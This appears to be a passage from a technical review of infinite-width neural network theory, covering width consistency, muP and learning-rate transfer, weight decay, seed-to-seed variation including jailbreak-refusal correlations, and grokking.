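Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of this kind in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks under muP, mostly on data that did not repeat, and used the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit.

| Data | Network | Width at which behavior settled | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
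| CIFAR-5M (synthetic images) | ResNet-18 | about 128 | one pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | about 512 | four passes, with heavy random alterations |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | four-layer transformer that fills in masked words | about 4,000 | one pass |
| C4 (web text) | GPT-2-style transformer | losses agreed early, then separated | 2.5 billion tokens |

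The width of a ResNet, a common image classifier, is the number of channels in each layer. All the widths at which behavior settled are within the range practitioners use, and GPT-3 is about three times as wide as the largest of these widths. But each width applies only to the training length listed beside it.

Networks of different widths agreed in their outputs on individual examples as well as in their loss. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Vyas and colleagues tracked the logit of the correct answer on single held-out examples, then measured the typical distance from the widest network's logits over many examples. This distance shrank steadily as networks widened, as did the difference between each width and the next. These results are stronger evidence of agreement than matching loss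 curves, although the held-out examples came from the same source as the training data.

Internal quantities also converged. The input sums of a ResNet's neurons followed a bell curve before training and clearly did not after training on CIFAR-5M, but their distribution was nearly the same at every large width. The networks had therefore moved far from their initial state and still matched across widths, which a kernel limit cannot explain. Feature kernels and the transformers' attention matrices converged too. These transformers were widened by enlarging each head while keeping the number of heads fixed, so the relevant limit is one where heads become copies of one another, and the result is weaker evidence about models that grow by adding heads.

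Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights, and it limits how big a gradient step can be before training becomes unstable. On CIFAR-5M, sharpness rose to a steady level and then fluctuated around it, and this pattern was consistent across large widths. Early in training, even the jumps in the loss caused by individual batches matched across widths.

This consistency depends on the scaling rule, as it did in the similar experiment by Atanasov and colleagues. When Vyas and colleagues widened a CIFAR-10 network under the NTK rule, it trained more slowly and its kernel adapted less to the task. Under the standard parameterization with a fixed learning rate, the widest transformers failed to learn properly.

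### Why longer training requires more width

On ImageNet and text, a narrow network follows the wide ones for a while and then falls behind, and this happens later in wider networks. Vyas and colleagues split the gap into variance, which comes from the random initial weights, and bias, which remains after averaging the outputs of many networks. Averaging removes the variance, which also shrinks in inverse proportion to width. In narrow networks the bias was much larger than the variance, so one wide network beat an average of many narrow ones.

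They traced the bias to the kernel in a simple case, where three-layer networks learned a quadratic function in the lazy regime. As in the kernel theory above, the error splits into components along the eigenvectors of the NTK, and each component shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Narrow and wide networks had almost the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and in narrow networks more of the target lay in the components that shrink slowly.

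An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose a wide network has 90% of its initial loss on a component with rate 1 and 10% on a component with rate 0.01, while a narrow network has 85% and 15%. The loss at time t is then

wide: 0.90 e^(−2t) + 0.10 e^(−0.02t)
narrow: 0.85 e^(−2t) + 0.15 e^(−0.02t).

At t = 0.1 the losses are 0.837 and 0.846, a difference of 1%. At t = 5 the fast component has vanished and the losses are 0.091 and 0.136, so the narrow network's loss is 50% higher. The splits differed from the start, but at t = 0.1 the fast component still made up most of both losses. To keep the gap at 1% until t = 5, the narrow network's split would have to be much closer to the wide one's, which requires more width. Averaging narrow networks does not help because they all have the same split.

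The kernels of ResNets trained on CIFAR-5M had the same pattern. Their eigenvalues were similar across widths, but the split was less favorable in narrower networks. This supports the explanation outside the lazy regime, though Vyas and colleagues also found that strong feature learning can reduce the effect.

Late in training, the losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 fitted the formula

loss = C n^(−β) + D

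almost perfectly, with constants C, D and β for each task. A good fit with β well above zero suggests that the loss does approach a finite limit, D. But the expansion in 1/width predicts β = 1 for every task, and the measured values differed between tasks and were far from 1. The first finite-width correction therefore does not describe these networks after long training, even under muP.

### Why repeated data breaks the agreement

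If a network trains on each example only once, its training loss measures performance on new data. If examples repeat, the network can also memorize them. Vyas and colleagues trained on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M for many passes. The training loss kept changing with width at every size they tried, even after averaging over networks, while the test loss converged. The losses were all close to zero, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale, and the differences in training loss were large in proportion but small in absolute terms.

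The disagreement was more serious with 50,000 images and half of the labels wrong. Test performance differed strongly between widths, and some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones. One possible explanation, inferred from the kernel analysis but not tested, is that wrong labels follow no broad pattern, so fitting them depends heavily on the slow components, where narrow and wide networks differ most. Developers often fine-tune language models with several passes over a small dataset, so agreement during pretraining does not guarantee agreement afterward.

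### When training time grows with the network

Vyas and colleagues caution that their results are for increasing width at a fixed training time. Developers train larger models for longer, which moves the networks further from the infinite-width limit and counteracts the closer match that greater width brings.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, let both grow together. They trained three-layer transformers with widths from 768 to 2,048 under muP, on generated images and on chess games. Each model received about the amount of data that makes the best use of its computing power. They then rescaled every loss curve:

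normalized loss = (current loss − L₀) / (final loss − L₀),

where L₀ is their estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Plotted against the fraction of training completed, the curves for all sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed by less than the unscaled curves of a single size differed between seeds, in some cases for the last half of training.

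A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose the loss follows a common empirical law, L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), for t training tokens and p parameters, in suitable units. The best use of computing power keeps the two power terms in the fixed ratio r = ν/μ at the end of training. After a fraction x of training, the normalized loss is then

(r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1),

which no longer contains the model's size. The match is sensitive to scaling choices. Replacing muP with one learning rate for all widths broke it in fully connected networks, even at sizes where the final losses were nearly identical.

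Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, repeated the test with language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, scaled in both width and depth using the CompleteP rule. The loss curves again matched, as long as three things stayed the same at every size: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its past updates. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which do not meet these conditions, did not match. In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, a departure from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss itself began to rise.

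These are the largest tests of consistency, but they measure only the loss. A larger model still ends with a lower loss than a smaller one, so the two have not learned the same function. Matching curves show that the models train at the same relative pace. As the calculation above shows, this follows from power laws without assuming anything about features or individual outputs.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studies how networks that learn several tasks in sequence forget the earlier ones. It compares finite networks with a simulation of the infinite-width limit instead of with the widest network available. Widening reduced forgetting toward the limit's level in fairly lazy networks but increased it in richer ones, so a finite network in the richer group forgot less than its infinite counterpart.

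### Why the standard parameterization works

Most developers use the standard parameterization (SP) rather than muP, and tune a single learning rate at each size. The derivation of muP showed that, in the infinite-width limit, an SP network's features stop changing if the learning rate is proportional to 1/n, and its outputs grow without bound if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than that. In practice, the best learning rate often falls only as 1/√n, yet training remains stable and the features change.

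In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) first tested other explanations. If finite-width errors accumulated over many layers or long training, the discrepancy should be smallest in shallow networks after one pass through the data, but it was larger there. Another proposal was that alignment between weight updates and activations weakens in wide networks. It did weaken during training, but by nearly the same amount at every width, even after about 2,000 batches. They also considered whether an early jump in the loss could move the network to a region where large steps are stable. In a two-layer linear model, this mechanism still required a learning rate of order 1/n.

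Their explanation is the loss function. The theory's prediction of instability holds for squared loss, whose gradient with respect to a logit is

logit − target.

If the logit reaches 1,000 and the target is 1, the gradient is 999, and this large number passes back into every layer. Language models and most classifiers instead use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Its gradient is

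probability − target,

which always lies between −1 and 1. The logits can therefore grow without destabilizing the layers below.

For a deep, fully connected network trained by plain SGD with a learning rate proportional to n^(−c), Haas and colleagues proved that cross-entropy gives three regimes:

- If c is at least 1, everything stays finite and the features freeze.
- If c is at least ½ but below 1, the logits grow like n^(1−c), while activations and gradients stay finite. Haas and colleagues call this controlled divergence.
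- If c is below ½, the activations and gradients explode as well.

At c = ½, features in the hidden layers change by an amount that does not depend on width, although the first layer still freezes. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 makes the logits about four times as large. The middle regime does not exist with squared loss.

They tested the theory on fully connected networks up to 16,384 wide and on GPT-style transformers up to 4,096 wide, with 1.4 billion parameters.

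| Setup | Approximate scaling of the highest stable or best learning rate |
|---|---|
| Deep fully connected, SGD, squared loss | 1/n |
| Deep fully connected, SGD, cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Two-layer fully connected, SGD, cross-entropy | constant |
| Deep fully connected, Adam, cross-entropy | 1/n |
| Transformer, SGD | 1/√n |
| Transformer, AdamW | 1/√n |
| Transformer, AdamW, normalization layers without trainable weights | closer to 1/n |

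The difference between the first two rows is strong evidence for the explanation, because only the loss function changes. The theory also implies that the choice of loss should matter much less under muP, where logits stay finite, and experiments with eight-layer networks on two image datasets confirmed this. The last two rows show that in transformers, the optimizer and the trainable weights in the normalization layers also affect the exponent. The transformer results with AdamW come from a single run at each setting.

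Another weakness of the theory is that it predicts the highest stable learning rate, which is not always the best one. When Haas and colleagues kept SP's initial weights but gave each layer its muP learning rate, the highest stable rate was independent of width, as predicted. On image data, however, the best rate fell as networks widened, so learning-rate transfer failed.

Shallow networks can also be far from the limit at any practical width. In three-layer networks trained with the same learning rate at every width, updates to the first two layers did not scale as predicted anywhere in the tested range. Haas and colleagues extrapolate that the predicted behavior would begin at a width of about 40 million.

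The transformers' logits did not diverge, although the theory predicts that they do at infinite width. The prediction assumes that width far exceeds the number of possible outputs, but a language model's vocabulary is usually several times larger than its width. An infinite network whose logits diverge puts all its probability on one answer, so it cannot predict the outputs of a language model that spreads its probability over many plausible next words.

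### Do different seeds produce the same model?

Because a feature-learning limit is deterministic, infinitely wide networks that see the same data in the same order all compute the same function. This would be convenient for AI alignment, because if large models were close to such a limit, a safety test of one training run would also apply to a second run of the same recipe. Measurements of language models give little support for this, at least at the sizes tested.

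*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although their losses kept falling. After that, larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest did not. On rare tokens, the models ended up further apart than they had been before training. One would expect larger models to converge faster if they approach a deterministic limit, but an average over all tokens can hide the divergence on rare ones.

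Training can fail with some random seeds. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new models to study variation between seeds and identified several outliers. At 410 million parameters, two of the nine new seeds had sudden spikes in their loss, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows that their final predictions were unusually far from those of the other seeds. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs with an ordinary recipe failed to converge. Internal structure can vary less between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale organization in models from four seeds, although one prominent structure developed differently in two of them.

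All these comparisons use ordinary text or internal structure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured safety-relevant behavior on unusual inputs. They took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each the same safety training under two further seeds, producing 150 models. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts, and calculated how closely these rates agreed between models.

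| What two models have in common | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the dataset nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two runs on the same data were thus only slightly more alike than two runs on different data. For one dataset, Chang and colleagues also separated the effects of the two things a seed controls, the initial weights and the order of the data. In a deterministic limit, sharing the data order would be enough to make two models identical. In practice, sharing it made no detectable difference. Models with the same data order but different initial weights had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave only 0.844, because tiny differences in processor arithmetic were enough to change the course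 of training.

This result is compatible with the theorems, which assume a suitable parameterization and a fixed training time. Chang and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens, and nobody has repeated the experiment while widening a network under muP. The correlation between pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion, so agreement did not increase steadily with size. For this behavior, a limit that predicts identical models poorly describes models of up to a billion parameters.

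Averages were more predictable than individual responses, but one run was still not enough. The dataset accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse overall, and the pretraining run for another 32%. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the typical error in the average rate from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

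## Does learning-rate transfer show that the theory is right?

Under muP, the learning rate that works best for a small model also works well for a much wider one. This learning-rate transfer is the best-known practical success of infinite-width theory, but recent experiments suggest that much of the effect has causes other than the one usually given. *σTransfer* (2026) repeats the usual explanation, that settings carry over because muP networks converge to a common limit. If that explanation is correct, every developer who reuses a small model's learning rate is testing the theory.

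### Tuning a small model to train a large one

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the method as muTransfer. A developer writes the large model in muP, trains many narrow versions of it with different settings, and then trains the large model once with the best settings found. The base learning rate, initial weight size and layer multipliers stay the same, and muP scales them for each layer by powers of the width. The team did not expect weight decay or other settings that control overfitting to transfer, because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

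The largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096. The team tuned a model with a width of 256 and 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as pretraining the large one. With the resulting settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and did about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the muTransfer model trained at higher numerical precision, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

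A test on BERT-large, Google's 350-million-parameter language model, had a clearer control. Training diverged when the team copied a small model's settings without muP. With muP, settings from a 13-million-parameter model gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have since studied muP in transformers with up to 10 billion parameters.

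Several model builders have adopted variants of muP. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models with published recipes. The evidence on other companies is less direct. Meta says it set the learning rates and initialization scales of each layer in Llama 4 with an internal technique called MetaP, which Kosson and colleagues think is probably similar to muP. They also note that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, though a citation does not show that OpenAI used the method. Adopting muP also doesn't eliminate tuning. According to *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), the smallest Falcon-H1 model has 35 extensively tuned muP multipliers.

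### Why muP divides Adam's learning rate by the width

For plain gradient descent, the muP learning rate in the hidden layers does not depend on width. Adam rescales the gradients, so it needs a different rule, which Kosson and colleagues derive from relative changes. Let W be a layer's weights, X its inputs and Y = WX its outputs, and write ‖W‖ for the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. Two ratios describe geometric alignment, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

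update alignment = ‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖)
weight alignment = ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖).

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives an exact identity:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (update alignment / weight alignment) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The aim is to keep the relative change in the layer's output the same at every width. Random initial weights have a weight alignment of about 1/√n. The derivation of muP assumes that update alignment does not shrink with width. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment in the identity then grows like √n, so the relative change in the weights must shrink like 1/√n.

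Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. A hidden layer of width n has n² weights, so ‖ΔW‖ is about ηn, while ‖W‖ starts at about √n. The relative weight change is therefore about η√n. For this to shrink like 1/√n, η must shrink like 1/n.

Suppose a developer makes a network 16 times as wide. The alignment ratio quadruples, so the relative weight change should fall to a quarter of its previous value. At a fixed learning rate, the relative weight change would instead quadruple, so muP divides the learning rate by 16.

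### How weight decay corrects the rule

Kosson and colleagues measured the alignment ratio while training language models with the LLaMA architecture, up to a width of 2,048 and a billion parameters. The ratio started at different values for different widths, as the derivation assumes, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. Wider networks therefore did not need smaller relative updates for most of training.

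They attribute much of the failure to large batches. Each update is a sum of contributions from all B tokens in a batch. A token's own contribution is fully aligned with its activations. Contributions from unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular to those activations, but there are so many that their combined effect is about √(B/n) times that of the token's own contribution. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, this factor is about 23. The update then acts on any single input much like a random matrix, so update alignment falls to about 1/√n. Early in training, update alignment stays high because the tokens' gradients resemble one another. The infinite-width theorems hold the batch size fixed while n grows, so the problem cannot arise in the limit.

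Learning rates still transfer in practice if developers handle weight decay in a particular way. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and AdamW usually does this by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is an adjustable coefficient. Each step of decay reduces ‖W‖² by about 2ηλ‖W‖². If the update is roughly perpendicular to the weights, it adds ‖ΔW‖². The two effects balance when

‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ),

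so the relative update eventually depends only on the product ηλ. With standard weight decay, muP divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, which makes the eventual relative update 4 times smaller. With independent weight decay, the developer also multiplies λ by 16, so the product and the eventual relative update stay the same.

The table applies these formulas to the network that became 16 times as wide. It gives relative feature change as a multiple of its value in the narrow network, and the last column assumes that the alignment ratio has fallen to 1.

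| Settings of the wide network | η | λ | Feature change at the start | Feature change later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No width scaling | same | same | 16 | 1 |
| muP, standard weight decay | 1/16 | same | 1 | 1/4 |
| muP, independent weight decay | 1/16 | 16 times | 1 | 1 |

Measurements agreed with the last two rows. Independent weight decay kept relative feature changes similar across widths, and the best learning rate transferred well. With standard weight decay, features in the wide network changed too little later in training, and transfer was poor. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) also reports that scaling weight decay with width keeps the relative update size constant.

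The first and last rows differ only at the start, so muP with independent weight decay acts mainly as a learning-rate warmup, a period of small steps before training reaches full speed. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the wide network's relative updates, compared with those it would make without muP, are multiplied after t steps by

1 / √(1 + 255 (1 − ηλ)^(2t)).

This factor starts at 1/16. For ηλ = 0.0004, a value from one of the experiments, it reaches one half after about 5,600 steps, though it rose faster in actual training.

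If warmup is what matters, an explicit warmup should be able to replace muP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing the scaling with several warmups. A linear warmup transferred poorly, even when it lasted for half of training. Adding an exponential warmup starting at 1/16 gave good transfer, although it could require tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. This is good evidence that muP's main benefit for the hidden layers comes early, but weaker evidence that weight decay is indispensable. Without any decay, the weights grow until they are mostly a sum of past updates, which also makes relative updates similar across widths. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates then transferred to some extent.

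### The learning rate of the embedding layer

muP changes several things at once, so Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested them separately. The embedding layer of a language model looks up a list of n numbers for each token. With AdamW, their versions of the standard parameterization (SP) and muP differ in four ways:

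| | SP | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate of the normalization layers | 1/n | constant |
| Initial variance of the output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention scores divided by (head size N) | √N | N |

The hidden layers' learning rate is proportional to 1/n in both. The embedding layer does not need this reduction because a lookup does not sum n products.

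They examined all 16 combinations in GPT-style transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048, mainly in runs of 10,000 steps with about a million tokens each. For each combination they measured three things:

- The predictability error is the mean squared error of a formula fitted to the final losses across widths and learning rates.
- The robustness exponent, κ, shows whether a mistake in the transferred learning rate matters less as width grows (negative κ) or more (positive κ).
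- The loss gap is the difference between the estimated loss at infinite width and the best such estimate for any combination.

For muP, the predictability error was 0.0034 and κ was −2.64. SP's error was about three times as large because training was unstable near the best learning rates. But its κ was also strongly negative, and its loss gap was only slightly worse. So SP allowed transfer in principle, but noisy losses made the best learning rate hard to identify. EleutherAI, an open research group, similarly points to work in which muP models fitted scaling laws more tightly than SP models.

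Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate brought SP to muP's level on all three measures. Giving muP the lower embedding rate made its training unstable. The embedding rate mattered most early in training. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it partway through a muP run, a loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 remained at the end, and earlier switches left larger gaps.

The initial size of the output weights had a negligible effect, although it is central to the derivation of muP. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that ordinary warmup compensates for the larger output weights. Haas and colleagues showed that cross-entropy loss also lets SP networks tolerate growing logits.

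A theory of how settings scale with width cannot explain the attention result. Switching SP to muP's attention rule, or muP to SP's, made κ large and positive, so transfer became fragile. But the head size was 64 at every width, so the two rules differed only by a constant factor of 8. Each configuration used a single random seed, and the models had at most about a billion parameters, so the finer differences between combinations may not be reliable.

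In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden, output and routing layers of larger models. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the blocks. The best separate rates were close to the best single rate and barely changed the loss. The models normalize queries and keys before computing attention scores. Scores calculated without this step grew with width, as *Tensor Programs V* had described for SP. Architectural changes may therefore have removed some of the instabilities that muP was meant to prevent.

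### A part of the loss that barely depends on width

*Tensor Programs V* ends its main argument with the puzzle that transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a width where the loss and the learned function are still improving. If the small model had already converged to the infinite-width limit, there would be no reason to train the large one.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, define when transfer is fast. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, so an error of size b in the log learning rate raises the loss by an amount proportional to b². Suppose that as the width n grows, the loss approaches its limit at a rate of n^(−α) and the best log learning rate approaches its limit at a rate of n^(−β). The extra loss from using a small model's learning rate then shrinks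 like n^(−2β). They call transfer fast if this extra loss shrinks faster than the gap between the small model's loss and its limit, which requires 2β > α. They prove that this is also the condition for tuning a small model to use compute more efficiently than tuning the target directly. With α = ½ and β = 1, for example, making the small model 16 times as wide reduces the loss gap by a factor of 4 and the extra loss from a wrong learning rate by a factor of 256.

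muP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks to decide whether a point lies outside a ball in 64 dimensions. The best learning rate under muP kept drifting as width grew, and converged too slowly for transfer to beat direct tuning. On another artificial task it jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so smaller models would have given misleading advice.

Learning rates transferred better in language models. In a four-layer Llama-style transformer trained with Adam on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate at width 128 was nearly optimal up to width 2,048, although the loss gap shrank only as n^(−0.52). To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues smoothed the path of the weights and split each step's reduction in loss into components. For each weight matrix, they multiplied the gradient by the update, made the product symmetric and calculated its eigenvalues,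 which add up to the change in loss to first order. The 60 largest components in each layer produced most of the improvement, and their total was nearly the same at every width. The remaining components reduced the loss more in wider models but depended less on the learning rate. The top components therefore mostly determined the best learning rate, while the gains from width came mainly from the others.

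The results were different for Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the strength of an update across its independent directions and so spreads learning over many more components. Only about the first ten components were stable across widths, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably suboptimal in wide models. This contrast with Adam supports the explanation, but other results complicate it. In a second language-model test, Muon's best rate again moved, but the loss was so flat that reusing the old rate made little difference. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had also used muP to choose settings for a large language model trained with Muon. When Ghosh and colleagues limited the number of equalized directions in a related optimizer, transfer improved greatly, yet the decomposition still resembled Muon's. They describe their evidence as qualitative, since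 measuring the convergence rates in realistic models would take too much compute.

### A proof for linear networks

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as width grows. The proof applies to linear networks of any depth in which full-batch gradient descent on squared loss trains only the hidden layers. It holds for a fixed dataset and number of steps, and it requires the infinite-width loss to have a unique best learning rate.

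One training example shows the idea. If the input has d coordinates and squared length d, the output of an infinitely wide muP network after one step is

f = ηLy,

where y is the target and L the number of trained layers. The best learning rate is therefore 1/L, whatever the width. At finite width n, the best rate differs from this by an amount of order 1/√n at most. In SP with a learning rate that does not scale with width, the initial output weights are √n times as large, and the best one-step rate goes to zero.

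After several steps, the output is a more complicated polynomial in η. Hayou proves that its coefficients and the best learning rate converge, but does not say how fast. In experiments, learning rates also transferred in ReLU networks trained with Adam, a case the proof does not cover.

The theorem confirms that an infinite-width limit can cause transfer, but not that it does so in language models, which have nonlinear layers, use Adam with weight decay, and train for many thousands of steps. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that convergence alone does not make transfer worthwhile, because a learning rate that converges slowly is little help at practical widths.

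### Do the explanations conflict?

The weight-decay and embedding explanations concern different layers. In the experiments of Kosson and colleagues, muP changes how the learning rates of the hidden and output layers scale, but the embedding rate does not depend on width with or without muP. Kalra and Barkeshli vary the embedding rate, among other things, but always make the hidden layers' learning rate proportional to 1/n and scale weight decay to keep ηλ constant. Because each study holds fixed the factor that the other finds important, both can be right if wide transformers need small early updates in their hidden layers and a fast-learning embedding layer.

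They disagree about how much weight decay helps. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some stable combinations transferred reliably without it, and that it could not fix some unstable ones. Weight decay made losses more predictable, but in runs of fixed length it also raised the estimated loss at infinite width. When the amount of data grew with the model, this increase mostly disappeared, but κ rose toward zero, making transfer less robust. Weight decay is thus only one way to keep feature changes equal across widths.

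The loss decomposition explains why the best learning rate can settle before the loss does, which is a separate question from what keeps training stable. It is compatible with either account of stability, though Muon may be a point of conflict. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon could control feature changes more simply than muP, because its update alignment may stay low and constant. If so, the drift that Ghosh and colleagues observed would mean that equal feature changes are not enough to hold the best learning rate constant.

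### What a correct scaling rule proves

Learning-rate transfer gives the theory some support. An analysis of wide networks produced muP's two requirements for Adam, a hidden learning rate proportional to 1/n and a constant embedding learning rate, and both proved useful in practice. The embedding result also supports muP's principle that no layer should stop learning as width grows.

Learning-rate transfer would probably succeed even if the infinite-width equations described trained transformers poorly. *Tensor Programs V* argued that muP should be the only parameterization that allows transfer across width. Kosson and colleagues cite later experiments by Katie Everett and coworkers in which the standard parameterization, with suitable learning rates for each layer, transferred as well as muP or better. The two parameterizations lead to different limits, so successful transfer doesn't show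 which limit real networks resemble.

No limit is needed at all if a developer fits a formula to small runs. Zhou and colleagues did this for models with N parameters trained on D tokens and obtained

best learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351).

The formula contains no theory of features, yet it beat their version of muTransfer on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the formula and 42.2% with muTransfer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because the muTransfer settings also had to carry over from shorter training runs. Kalra and Barkeshli note that a fitted formula can be rewritten so that its adjusted learning rate is constant across sizes, as in muP.

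A prediction of the best learning rate also doesn't need to be precise to be useful. Hayou found that longer training widened the range of nearly optimal rates, so the right order of magnitude was often enough. A rule can also make the best learning rate more stable without improving the trained models. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested models with about 10 million to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied by a factor of 2 under muP and 5 under the default initialization, yet the default gave a lower loss at every size.

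Kosson and colleagues tested an assumption behind the rule, which is a stronger check than testing the rule's output, and found that the assumption failed for most of training. This does not contradict the infinite-width theorems, which hold the batch size and number of steps fixed as the width n grows. In practice, if a developer keeps the batch size and the number of tokens per parameter constant, the number of steps grows like n², so a network 16 times as wide trains for 256 times as many steps.

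Standard muP gives no rule for this change. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that muP transferred the best peak learning rate across widths in mixture-of-experts models, but that longer runs still needed lower peaks. It added a cube-root rule, under which training 8 times as long halves the learning rate. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) also notes that muP does not directly cover training on more data, and argues that developers should transfer an effective learning rate that combines η with weight decay.

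The direct comparisons of losses, outputs and feature kernels by Vyas and colleagues are better evidence for a feature-learning limit than transfer is, because they measure the quantities that the limit describes. Transfer concerns only the learning rate that minimizes an average loss, and that rate can depend on which inputs are averaged. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted the test images by how much the network relied on the smaller, width-dependent components to learn them. On the easiest quarter, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every width. On the hardest 5%, it fell as the networks widened, and the rate chosen on the small model worked noticeably worse. A learning rate could therefore transfer very well on the average loss and still be wrong for the unusual inputs that a developer mainly cares about.

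## Can the limits predict which abilities a model acquires, and when?

Knowing a model's best learning rate does little to predict what the model will be able to do. Theorists have approached the question of abilities through four phenomena: grokking, in which a network generalizes long after fitting its training data; in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt; the learning of algorithms; and scaling laws for the loss.

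### Grokking

Modular addition is the standard example of grokking. A network is trained on some of the possible pairs of a and b to compute the remainder of a + b after division by 113. It soon answers all the training pairs correctly while doing little better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the others jumps. Accuracy measured before the jump gives almost no sign that it is coming.

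Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as a change of regime. The network first fits the training data with nearly fixed features, as a kernel would, and generalizes only once its features have changed. Their toy network has D inputs and n hidden neurons:

f(x) = (α/n) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The target is ½(v·x)², which depends on a single direction v. Multiplying out the network's formula gives

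f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx,

where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors wᵢ, and M is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. The network matches the target everywhere if w̄ = 0 and M = vvᵀ/(αε).

At the start, M is the identity matrix, so it treats all directions alike. With ε = 1, the initial NTK has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions of the input and 2/D² for quadratic ones, so if D = 100, the network learns linear components 50 times as fast. It first fits the quadratic labels with a linear function, which lowers the training loss but raises the test loss. Later M stretches along v, the linear part fades, and the test loss falls. In one run this began after 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data.

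The explanation requires training that starts in the lazy regime, an initial kernel that suits the task poorly, and a dataset of intermediate size. The kernel needs about D² examples to learn a quadratic target, while a network that learns features needs about D. With D = 100, grokking should therefore occur between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, the network never generalizes, and with more, training and test loss fall together.

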